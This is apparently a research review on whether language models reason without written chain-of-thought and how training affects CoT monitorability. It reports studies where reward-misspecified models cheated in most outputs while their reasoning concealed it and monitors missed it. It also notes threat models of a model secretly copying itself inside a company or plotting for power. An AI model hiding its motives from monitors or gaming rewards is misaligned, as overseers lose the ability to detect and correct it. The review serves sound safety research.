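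In 2026, Redwood Research and its partners estimated how much today's models can work out before they write, which the theorems do not quantify. Their paper, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff), reports tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

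"Time" here is how long a person takes, not how long the model runs. It is the average time in which someone with a calculator, paper and pencil, but no language model, solves the question. For some benchmarks the researchers had measured times, and for others they ran small trials. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples from people. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which we can write as

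$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

where *t* is the human time, *b* sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. At *t* = *h* the model is right half the time.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Since 2019 the horizon of the leading models has doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Over three years, the central estimate implies growth of a little under eightfold, and the interval ranges from about threefold to more than ninetyfold. Extending the central trend gives a horizon of roughly 25 minutes by 2030.

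The researchers also measured a question's difficulty by the number of reasoning tokens in the shortest correct attempt out of eight by OpenAI's o3-mini. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon had doubled every 437 days (341 to 571). So without reasoning in text, GPT-5.5 could answer half the time on questions that took the older o3-mini at least 1,500 tokens. At least for GPT-5.5, most of those tokens can't have been necessary sequential steps.

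The three-minute figure measures human work, so it is only a rough guide to how much reasoning happens inside the model. It likely overstates that reasoning on questions that test recall, where a model may know a result that a person has to derive. It is also likely to err in the other direction. Ward and colleagues call it a lower bound, because a model trained to reason at length may do badly when it has to answer at once. The figure also averages over very different tasks, so a model may be far above it in some areas and far below it in others.

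### How far ahead hidden states look during reasoning

The reasoning a model can do when it must answer at once may differ from the reasoning it does when it is free to write. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two models in the middle of their reasoning. One was Qwen3-32B, an open model that can reason at length. The other was a smaller Qwen model that they trained on their own tasks by reinforcement learning. The smaller model wrote about a tenth as much and was more decisive, so they treat its planning as an upper bound on how much to expect.

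The researchers gave both models problems from 12 tasks and trained a separate set of probes for each layer. Each probe used the hidden state at a single token of the reasoning. One predicted each of the next eight tokens, another the total length of the reasoning, and a third the final answer. The researchers turned open questions into multiple choice to make the answers easy to predict. If a model had a full plan at the start, the probes should be able to predict its outcome long before the text reached it.

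On tasks that need explicit steps, probes couldn't read the answer until the model had written the steps out. In the parity task, the model counts through a sequence in writing to determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times. When it had one digit left to count, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 51% in both models, which is about chance. After the last digit, the probability rose to 97% in the smaller model and 94% in Qwen3-32B. In another task, the model had to decide whether two points lay on the same loop of links, and the probe could read the answer only once the written path was complete.

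On knowledge questions, by contrast, probes could often pick up the answer within the first few tokens. This was true of CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, and MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects. But on nearly all tasks these early guesses were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond without reasoning, and much less accurate than its answers after reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression of the answer and not the result of a plan.

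The probes for upcoming tokens gave much the same result. In the smaller model, the probe's top five predictions included the right token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens. Accuracy then fell, fastest on knowledge questions and more slowly on parity and the loop task, where the written steps follow a fixed pattern. The length of the reasoning was mostly unpredictable from its beginning, except on parity, where it depends on the length of the input, which the model already has.

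Xu and colleagues also tested stopping the reasoning when a probe was confident after the first five tokens, and having the model answer directly. With a strict threshold, this cut short Qwen3-32B's reasoning on 16.2% of the CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions, 1.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions, and none of the parity questions. Average accuracy over all tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points.

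A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. These probes read one position at a time, so they would miss a plan spread over many positions, the way DeepSeek-V3 spread its intermediate values above the dots. The parity result is still striking, and the architecture can't explain it. Parity only requires counting, which a circuit of fixed depth can do, so the problem is in TC⁰. These models don't work out the answer in advance because their training didn't lead them to, though different training might lead them to do so.

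### Better use of the same depth

One objection to the argument from architecture is that a model can write less by making better use of its existing layers. Several results support this objection.

The clearest evidence comes from *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026), which tested whether small models that reason by feeding hidden states back in place of words actually use those extra steps. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with three to six steps, a small GPT-2 model trained to answer at once got 76% right, and one trained with the hidden steps got 98%. But the second model gave almost the same answers when the researchers removed its hidden steps. They then trained models that could answer at once, reason in words or reason in hidden steps, all on the same data. With one method, answering at once was exactly as accurate on the logic puzzles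 as using hidden steps, and with the other it was within 0.4 percentage points. The gain had come from training on worked solutions, which taught a model with the same number of layers to do in one pass what it had earlier failed to do.

When the same approach was tried on school arithmetic, models that could reason in words still did better that way than with hidden steps. In the separately trained models, GPT-2 scored 17% when answering at once and 42% when reasoning in words, while a Llama model with a billion parameters scored 30% and 59%. These are tiny models, though, and much larger ones now do such arithmetic without writing out the steps.

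Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, distinguish what a model can carry out from what it can discover in training. They used the star-shaped graphs from the work on next-token prediction, asked models only for the first step of the path, and trained each model on paths of a single length. A small transformer learned to look three steps ahead, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which they could test only with examples in the prompt, reached seven. These figures are generous because a model counts as successful if it reliably beats chance for at least one number of branches. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help.

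Yet small transformers in earlier work had learned to look at least 15 steps ahead when their training mixed short paths with long ones. Their layers were capable of the computation, but models trained on hard cases alone, with only the final answer as feedback, didn't learn the method. Similarly, the large models could solve some eight-step problems after training on five-step ones, but only guessed after training directly on eight-step problems.

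He and colleagues encountered this too. They trained models to write down the orientation only after every second rotation, or at longer intervals, and all of them stayed at chance. Models that got feedback on the orientation at every position could follow about 30 rotations in a single pass with four layers. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, but it scored no more than 3% when it had to follow just four rotations without written reasoning, compared with 62% when it could write. Comparing it with the small models is a little unfair, since Qwen had to look up the effect of each rotation in its prompt while the small models had memorized them. But Qwen did just as badly on simpler versions of the problem that a fixed-depth circuit can solve, so its failure wasn't due to a lack of layers.

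The growth of time horizons supports the same conclusion. Sheffield and colleagues estimate from the trend in open models that the depth of standard transformers will double every three to four years, but no-CoT horizons have doubled about once a year. Depth may have grown faster in closed models, but probably not by enough to explain the difference, so most of the growth in horizons must have come from models storing more knowledge and using their layers better.

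So the reply is right that the boundary can move without any change in architecture. This matters for lookahead training because models seem to lack feedback on intermediate results, and a lookahead objective provides some. Two-token training helped small models find the first step on such graphs, but nobody has tested whether it also raises the number of steps a large model can take without writing them out.

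Even a model that uses its layers perfectly can do only a limited amount of reasoning in each pass. A model that does more per pass writes down fewer intermediate results, but it still has to write some, as in the earlier example of a 100-step problem.

### Which tasks could leave the text

Tasks with few steps, or with steps that can run in parallel, are the most likely to move from written reasoning into the model's internal computation. They include counting, combining a handful of known facts, multiplying numbers of moderate size, choosing the first move of a short plan and answering most knowledge questions. Models already do many of these without text, and where they don't, as with parity, the architecture doesn't prevent it. How much reasoning moves also depends on how far ahead the training objective looks. MTP suits short sums, while predicting a summary of all the later text could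 also cover longer solutions.

A model has to write out some of its reasoning when each step of a task depends on the result of the one before and the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Examples are running a long program by hand and tracking a sequence of rotations much longer than the model's layers can combine.

It is hard to say where most real problems fall. When He and colleagues replaced the reasoning of four open models with filler, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. On harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Qwen3-32B lost 69 to 82 points. These drops show how much the models rely on their text now, but not how much of it they would need after different training.

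Oversight depends more on how many reasoning steps harmful behaviour takes than on how many the average task takes. Ward and colleagues think that three minutes' worth of reasoning could be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction, or whether a situation looks like a test. Limited depth doesn't stop a model from making decisions this short without text, with or without lookahead training. Sheffield and colleagues expect that setting up a hidden copy of a model inside a company, or plotting over a long period to gain power, would take a long series of dependent steps. A plain transformer would have to write out at least some of those steps.

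## What reinforcement learning on long outputs does to the role of the text

Multi-token prediction rewards a model for looking a few tokens ahead. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can reward a model for looking much further ahead, because the model may write thousands of tokens before a program checks the answer and gives the whole output a single reward. RLVR is the kind of training most likely to encourage a model to settle on its answer long before writing it, but it also taught models to write the long reasoning that overseers now read.

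### One reward for every token

Developers commonly have a model try each question several times and then compare the attempts. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a simple form of this method. The model writes *G* outputs for a question *q*, and output *i* earns a reward $R_i$, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then changes the parameters θ in proportion to

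$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\,(R_i - \bar{R}) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid q,\, y_{i,<t}),$$

averaged over many questions. Here $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the *G* outputs, $y_{i,t}$ is token *t* of output *i*, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to that token after everything before it. The difference $R_i - \bar{R}$, called the advantage, is how far the output's reward lies above or below the group's average.

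If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The formula applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt. In a correct attempt, training therefore makes both the crucial intermediate result and a digression that led nowhere more likely. Their probabilities diverge only over many attempts, because helpful steps appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, while the increases and decreases for useless tokens roughly cancel.

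Suppose a model correctly solves (17+25)×3 by writing 42 and then 126. The update can make success more likely in two ways. First, it raises the probability of writing 42 at that point, and of writing 126 once 42 has been written, which makes the text more useful to later steps. Second, as in next-token training, the part of the update that raises the probability of 126 also adjusts the hidden states at earlier positions, so the hidden states over the question come to favour 126. If those states already contain a rough estimate of the answer, training may sharpen it until the written 42 no longer affects the answer.

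A simplified calculation shows when the reward favours the text. Suppose the model relies on its written steps in a share *w* of attempts and on a hidden estimate in the rest, and that these routes give the right answer with probabilities *a* and *b*. The average reward, *J*, and its rate of change with *w* are then

$$J = wa + (1-w)b, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dw} = a - b.$$

If the written route is right 98% of the time and the hidden one 60%, training pushes the model to rely more on its text. If both are right 98% of the time, the derivative is zero, and the reward pushes the model neither toward using the text nor away from it. Real training also changes *a* and *b*, so a question can move from one case to the other as the model improves.

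MTP instead trains its heads to predict whatever comes next in the training text. If the text after the token 25 contains a mistaken 43, predicting it lowers the loss just as much as predicting a correct 42 would. Reinforcement learning gives no credit for predicting upcoming tokens. A model earns the full reward if it ends at 126, even if it could not have predicted its own second step, and earns nothing for a failed attempt, even if it predicted every token.

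Reinforcement learning also gives far less guidance per token than multi-token prediction (MTP) does. A model with four MTP heads has four targets at every position, while in reinforcement learning an output of 5,000 tokens receives a single reward. That reward depends on the final answer, however distant, but gives little information about what would be worth computing early. On a hard problem, the easiest way to increase the reward may be to write another useful step.

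### When leaving out a step pays

This changes if developers charge for length, as many do because long reasoning is slow and expensive. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compare three ways to shorten it. One of them, L1, puts a target length *b* in the prompt and subtracts a penalty for missing it:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,\bigl|\,b - |y|\,\bigr|,$$

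where |*y*| is the length of the output and α sets the price per token.

Suppose a model is solving (17+25)×3. If it writes out the 42, it uses 30 tokens and is right 98% of the time. If it skips that step, it uses 10 tokens and is right 93% of the time. With a target of 10 tokens, writing the step incurs a penalty of 20α. The last column of the table shows the results once the model is better at doing the addition internally.

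| Penalty per token (α) | Average reward, step written | Step left out, 93% accurate | Step left out, 97% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.004 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Leaving out a step raises the model's reward when the penalty avoided is larger than the accuracy lost. A penalty of 0.001 is too small to remove the step at first, but it is large enough once the model can do the addition internally with 97% accuracy. The same penalty can therefore remove more steps as a model improves. A step that the model can do internally only 10% of the time is much less likely to be removed, because α would have to exceed 0.044 before skipping it raised the reward.

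The result also depends on how developers apply the pressure. With a target of 30 tokens, L1 would penalize the shorter output, so the model would keep the step. A second method, ThinkPrune, cuts off every attempt at a fixed limit and rewards whatever answer the model has reached by then, so the model gets no extra reward for shortening an output already under the limit. A third compares attempts at the same question. Among correct attempts of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, the shortest gets a bonus, the middle one gets nothing and the longest gets a penalty. The bonus and penalty would be the same for attempts of 10, 15 and 20 tokens, so this pressure doesn't weaken as the reasoning gets shorter.

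Long-horizon training doesn't require a length penalty or a reward for what the reasoning text contains, because a developer can train on long outputs and reward only the answer. If a length penalty or a grader that reads the reasoning makes the text less useful, that isn't evidence that a distant reward does so. Some pressure on length always remains, however, because every training run has a maximum output length, and an output that reaches it before giving an answer usually gets no reward.

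### Dependence after answer-only training

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* provides the most direct evidence on answer-only rewards. It introduced the CIR score, which measures how much a model's answer changes as the model reads more of its own reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 puzzle-like tasks and measured CIR before and after training. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1, which means that cutting the reasoning short hardly affected the answer in those cases.

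Another model also tried to work out the answer from the reasoning, with and without the question. If the reasoning is complete, seeing the question should make no difference. This measure, sufficiency, fell on 17 tasks. In one task, the trained model applies a series of operations to a grid of numbers. Its reasoning shrank to a general plan without the intermediate grids, though its accuracy improved. But on geometry problems, it kept writing out the calculations and relied on them more.

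The researchers then repeated the training but made the model answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and sufficiency had ended below 0.15, models trained to answer immediately did slightly better than models trained to reason in text, by about 5 percentage points on average. On the other tasks, models trained to reason in text did 18 points better. The simplified calculation predicts this pattern. When a model can learn a task equally well without writing, rewarding only the answer gives the text no particular role.

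Tasks with a higher CIR before training also tended to have a higher one afterward. For eight tasks on which CIR had ended near zero, the researchers first trained the model to imitate 64 worked solutions from a stronger model, without their final answers. After the same reinforcement learning, CIR rose to about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the worked solutions. The same kind of reward can therefore leave a model relying on its text or ignoring it, depending on how the model reasons when training begins.

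This supports part of the case against long-horizon training, since the model came to depend less on the text in nearly half the tasks. But Qwen2.5-3B had no earlier training in long reasoning, and many of the tasks didn't require it. Leading models first train extensively on worked solutions, then on much harder problems than these. CIR reliably rose only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, which are probably the closest to the conditions leading models train under.

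### Monitorability in large training runs

Researchers outside the leading companies can't run such tests on the largest models. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI's researchers first published in December 2025, follows two of the company's own training runs, but it measures what a monitor can learn from the text and not whether the answer depends on it. Its main score is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

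The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with some property, such as cheating, that the monitor detects, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that catches 80% of cheating and raises a false alarm on 10% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The 13 evaluations are of three kinds. In some, the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding the user's opinion, and the monitor has to tell whether this influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few known solutions, and the monitor has to find one of them in the reasoning. For example, one physics question about the speed of a muon has three known solutions. In the remaining evaluations, the outcome shows what the model must have done, as when its program passes tests that are impossible to pass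 without cheating.

The two runs produced early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, monitorability rose considerably at first and then stayed largely steady, apart from a marked drop in the middle of the Codex Max run. Most of these changes tracked how much reasoning the models wrote. For o3, monitorability fell on three of the simpler evaluations. The researchers attributed two of these declines to shorter reasoning and the third to a weakness in their metric.

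They concluded that reinforcement learning at that scale did not materially reduce monitorability, but stressed that they had only two runs. The score also changed with the length of the reasoning, so the runs can't show how the training would have affected reasoning of constant length. OpenAI's November 2026 study gave a more pessimistic outlook for future models, so the finding may not extend to systems much stronger than o3.

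In a further experiment, OpenAI trained models of different sizes, with a roughly hundredfold range of pretraining compute, and gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. Because each model could write more or less reasoning, OpenAI could compare a large model that wrote little with a small one that wrote a lot and solved about as many problems. The small model was generally easier to monitor. Choosing it means slightly lower performance and more computation when the model runs, which OpenAI calls the "monitorability tax".

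This fits the view that models write out what they can't work out internally, since a larger model can do more computation per token. But OpenAI trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend. The experiment also varied model size, not the training reward, so it shows how much a longer output helps an overseer but not whether a distant reward makes the model rely on that output.

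### Early gains that don't last

Other researchers had also noticed that monitorability rises early in reinforcement learning, although the reward includes no term for it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how general this is. They trained two open models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, code, science or instruction-following, and on mixtures of these. They put misleading hints and similar cues into questions, and a monitor read the reasoning to determine whether the model had used them.

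The size of the gain depended on the training data, and monitorability did not reliably improve with performance. Within the first 300 steps, g-mean² rose by up to 0.17 with instruction-following data, 0.11 with mathematics and 0.06 with science. These figures use the best checkpoint in that period, so they somewhat overstate the typical gain. Over the next 500 steps, models trained on instruction-following gained a further 0.03, those trained on science gained nothing, and those trained on mathematics lost 0.04.

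Xiong and colleagues looked for an explanation of the gains in the models' attention patterns. In checkpoints with higher monitorability, the answer tokens tended to attend less to the reasoning and more to the question, the opposite of what we would expect if the gains came from heavier use of the reasoning. The outputs of these checkpoints were also more predictable, as if the model had settled into a few standard ways of working that a monitor could follow easily. Attention weights don't measure causal influence, but the attention result is a good reason not to treat a rise in monitorability as a rise in dependence on the reasoning.

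They separately tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning by changing the reasoning's conclusion and seeing whether the answer changed with it. In the 4-billion-parameter model, checkpoints that were easier to monitor usually followed the edited conclusion more often. In the smaller model, the relationship held for mathematics but was much less consistent on general questions. So monitorability and dependence can rise together, though the attention results suggest that one doesn't cause the other.

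The experiment closest to the claim about long horizons changed only the maximum length of outputs during training. Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on the same mathematics problems with three different limits and obtained these g-mean² scores:

| Limit in training | Average | Mathematics | Code | Science | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
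| 6,144 tokens | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Training with a looser length limit slightly improved performance but lowered monitorability. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a tight limit makes reasoning more focused, while a loose one lets it become diffuse and repetitive. OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor doesn't contradict this, because OpenAI varied how much a finished model wrote, not the limit during training. The result is some evidence for the claim, but it comes from one small model, and the proposed mechanism is that a monitor fails to follow a long text, not that the model no longer needs to write.

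Both models were also harder to monitor on difficult questions than on easy ones, which weakens the argument that hard problems keep reasoning visible. On logic puzzles of three sizes, monitorability fell as the puzzles grew. Xiong and colleagues think that when a model can't solve a problem reliably, it falls back on the hint without writing that it did. A difficult question makes written reasoning necessary only if the model solves it, and a planted hint lets the model answer without doing so.

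### When the reward and the instructions disagree

Yan and Hewitt studied a common flaw in answer-only training, which is that the reward doesn't match what the prompt asks for. They took three open models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters and trained two versions of each on the same prompts. One version earned rewards for doing the task as instructed, and the other for something else:

- In a writing task with a word limit, it earned the reward for exceeding the limit.
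- In a task that asked it to score two equally good responses, it earned the most for strongly preferring the one written by Google's Gemini.
- In a programming task, it earned the reward for code that passed some of the tests but not all of them.

The versions trained with the wrong reward learned to cheat in 87% of their outputs on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read the instructions and the reasoning, but not the output, flagged only 18% of the cheating. Its average g-mean² was 0.13, well below that of a coin flip, and no model scored above 0.31 on any task. The metric corrects for cheating that would have occurred anyway. A stronger monitor did only a little better than a weak one, and no better on the scoring task, where the reasoning rarely gave Gemini as a reason for the choice.

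In the writing task, the models reasoned mainly about staying within the limit, then wrote up to three times that limit. In some of the programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code". This is unsurprising given how the policy gradient assigns credit. If a model writes a sincere plan to obey the limit and then exceeds it, the plan's tokens receive the same credit as the output that earned the reward, and nothing in the reward would correct the plan.

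A further test suggests that the text still influenced the output in two of the tasks. Yan and Hewitt took reasoning from the cheating models and gave it to the original models, which had never learned to cheat. On the scoring task, the original models also gave skewed scores at a high rate, because the reasoning often ended with the scores and the models copied them. On the writing task, long lists of topics to cover led to overlong texts. The reasoning could therefore still steer the output without revealing the motive. The programming runs with almost no reasoning are a better example of a model not relying on its text.

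These results show that answer-only training can teach behaviour that the written reasoning doesn't reveal, but they provide little evidence about long horizons. The cheating was simple enough to need no reasoning, and in the writing task the cheating models reasoned for only 144 words on average. Monitorability also stayed low as the cheating spread, rather than falling from a high level. The cause was the mismatch between the prompt and the reward. Adding an inferred description of the reward to some of the training prompts raised detection from 18% to 85%.

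### Reasoning that drifts away from English

After reinforcement learning, some models write reasoning that is hard to read. The best-known example is OpenAI's o3, which produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". OpenAI reported in March 2026 that some terms in o3's reasoning changed meaning during a training stage aimed only at capabilities. Commenters under the post *the unintelligibility is ours* discuss at length whether rewarding only the answer generally has this effect.

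One side argues that drift is the default unless developers intervene, because a reward based only on the answer doesn't tie words to their ordinary meanings. Its supporters cite o3 and DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which went through reinforcement learning without first imitating human reasoning. R1-Zero's output was hard enough to read that DeepSeek changed its method for R1. Supporters argue that other models' reasoning is readable because developers applied pressure to the text, openly or by accident.

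Others reply that o3 is the exception. Models from many other developers write fairly ordinary English, including some that are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. They think the style of the reasoning comes mostly from the examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning starts, and that o3's odd phrases are a defect that doesn't improve performance. They also object that if every readable model counts as the product of hidden intervention, no observation could count against the theory of default drift. That objection is fair, but developers rarely disclose what they did to the reasoning text, so the models now available can't settle the dispute.

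Figures on mixed languages are also inconclusive. A participant quotes tests by the evaluator Apollo Research in which 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% of GPT-5's. That is a 34-fold increase, but only about one token in 180. The foreign words often made sense in context, and were more common when the model was stuck in a loop.

The evidence for illegible reasoning in open models has weakened. An earlier study found that DeepSeek-R1 often wrote illegible reasoning. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the study's code with a different company hosting the model. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. The average score fell from 4.30 to 2.28, and the share of outputs scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to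 zero. R1 also answered slightly more questions correctly, which suggests that the first host had been running a damaged version. The original study's author accepted the criticism. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar trouble reproducing the effect in open models, and problems with using language models to judge legibility.

Even clear evidence that the text drifts away from ordinary language wouldn't show that answers depend less on it, since an answer can still depend on text that only the model can interpret. In the first R1 experiment, 71% of the answers that followed highly illegible reasoning were wrong, so illegible reasoning was not a better way to reach answers, at least in that experiment.

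### Shorter reasoning

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested the effects of length pressure by training three open reasoning models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They used the three methods described above, with several target lengths for L1, which gave them 15 trained versions to compare with the originals.

Their measure of faithfulness is whether the reasoning helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. The observer, another language model, sees the model's answer about one patient, for example, and has to predict its answer about a patient who differs slightly. If the observer is right with probability $a_{\text{no}}$ without the reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the score is

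$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}.$$

An observer who improves from 60% to 75% has closed 0.15 of a possible 0.40, which gives a score of 37.5%.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 versions. In Olmo3-7B, L1 shortened the reasoning by about 70% and reduced the faithfulness score from 38.4% to around 21%. But in Qwen3-8B, the method that compares attempts with one another cut the reasoning by 65%, and the score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. Across all versions, the change in faithfulness was only loosely related to the change in length.

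It was much more closely related to whether the model gave the same answer when asked the same question again. The original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its reasoning gave this as the deciding factor. After L1 training, the reasoning still presented raised glucose as the main risk, but the model predicted diabetes in 91% of attempts for patients with diabetic levels, about half for those with borderline levels and a quarter for those with normal ones. Its score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8% because the answers no longer followed reliably from the factor named in the reasoning. The answers may have depended less on the text, or the training may have made the model more erratic. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

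Monitorability declined less. Lewis-Lim et al. gave the models cues such as a user's political leanings, or a remark that most colleagues favoured a particular diagnosis. Models with much shorter reasoning generally still acknowledged the cue's influence about as often as before, probably because doing so takes only one sentence. Monitorability fell only where training had compressed the reasoning very heavily relative to the original model's, regardless of its absolute length in tokens. Such a test might not detect the loss in the worked example, where a penalty removes an intermediate result, because a model can omit its arithmetic and still acknowledge a cue.

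### Rewards on the reasoning itself

Direct rewards on the reasoning text have the most obvious effects. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes an experiment with the opposite aim, which rewarded a model about the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability dropped sharply, at first mainly because the model wrote much less. It kept falling after the length had stabilized, and some of the reasoning came to consist of a single filler word such as "Weasel".

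In another run, they penalized the model for mentioning three specific topics, including cheating on its tasks. The penalty had a small effect on one of the 13 evaluations and no general effect on the rest. The topics rarely came up in the training problems, so the model had few opportunities to learn to avoid them. Penalizing a few specific topics may therefore do limited damage, though a single run is weak evidence.

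Developers have also applied such pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which the language models that assigned rewards could see the reasoning. Anthropic has made the same mistake with several of its models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which presents evidence that the error did not damage monitorability. Even so, these accidents make it harder to learn about long-horizon training from finished commercial models. If such a model's reasoning is uninformative or unusually tidy, that could result from a grader having read the text rather than from the distance between the question and the reward.

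## Whether the objective or general capability is the cause

A model that predicts text better can usually work out more without writing down its reasoning. So if a developer adopts a lookahead objective and its next model depends less on written reasoning, the objective may be responsible, or the new model may just be better at predicting text. It is hard to tell which from the models now in use, because they have improved quickly and in many ways at once.

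### What perplexity measures

Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity. They give the model a text and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.2 after "I", then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these numbers are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, 1.54, is the log-perplexity:

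$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}).$$

This is the next-token training loss per token. Perplexity is $e^{\ell}$, about 4.6 in the example, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. Developers usually report it for the base model, which is the model after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

A base model predicts each token in a single forward pass, so perplexity partly measures no-CoT capability. If a text contains "(17+25)×3 = 126" without intermediate steps, the model has to do the whole calculation in its hidden states to predict 126. Raising the probability of 126 from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss on that token by 2.2. But if only one token in a thousand requires this kind of calculation, log-perplexity falls by just 0.0022, and getting slightly worse at predicting which synonym a text uses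 could cancel that gain. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore differ a lot in what they can calculate without writing out the steps.

OpenAI released perplexity scores for its base models in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki thinks most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data.

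*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14%. The scores cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. The concern over Astra came about seven months into the faster period.

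### OpenAI's study of what changes monitorability

OpenAI's study of 10 November 2026 linked lower base-model perplexity and some architectural changes to better reasoning without a chain of thought. It also linked reinforcement learning and model-generated data to greater control over the chain of thought. Only the first result bears directly on whether a model needs its written reasoning. It shows how many answers a model could reach without that text, but doesn't show how many answers are actually independent of the text when the model writes it.

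A lookahead objective could count as a change in pretraining, because it alters the loss, or as a change in architecture, because MTP adds heads. The study's summary mentions "some architectural changes" but doesn't name MTP or any other lookahead objective. Its results support capability and architecture as causes, but they don't show whether the prediction horizon has a separate effect.

### A check on open models

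In the 5 December 2026 analysis that linked lower perplexity to greater no-CoT capability, draganover calls on all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026) gives details of the analysis, but an AI model wrote this summary, so its figures warrant some caution.

The check on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, covered 25 models. Their perplexity was measured on one alignment team's internal code, documents and Slack messages. Private text is a good choice because a model can score well on text from its training data by remembering it.

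Testing closed models was harder because users can't always switch off a model's reasoning. The analysis excluded any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of the samples. For the others, it counted each sample with reasoning as wrong. A model that reasoned on 8% of the samples could lose up to 8 percentage points of accuracy, making its no-CoT capability look lower than it is.

According to Barlark, the post estimates that without visible reasoning, an internal OpenAI model can do tasks that take a person 25 minutes (with a range of 15 to 50 minutes). Redwood estimated about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and its central trend would not have reached 25 minutes until about 2030. The two estimates may rest on different tasks, so they may not be comparable. If they are roughly comparable, capability without visible reasoning has recently grown much faster than doubling once a year, which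 fits the faster fall in perplexity.

Memorization can also distort no-CoT scores. A model that has seen a test question and its answer in training can answer immediately, which looks the same as reasoning in hidden states. Newer models have had more chances to see older tests, so this contamination could make no-CoT capability seem to rise across generations even if the models reasoned no better. Contamination alone would not explain a sudden jump by one model unless that model's training data contained many more of the questions.

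### Recurrent depth and the dispute over Astra

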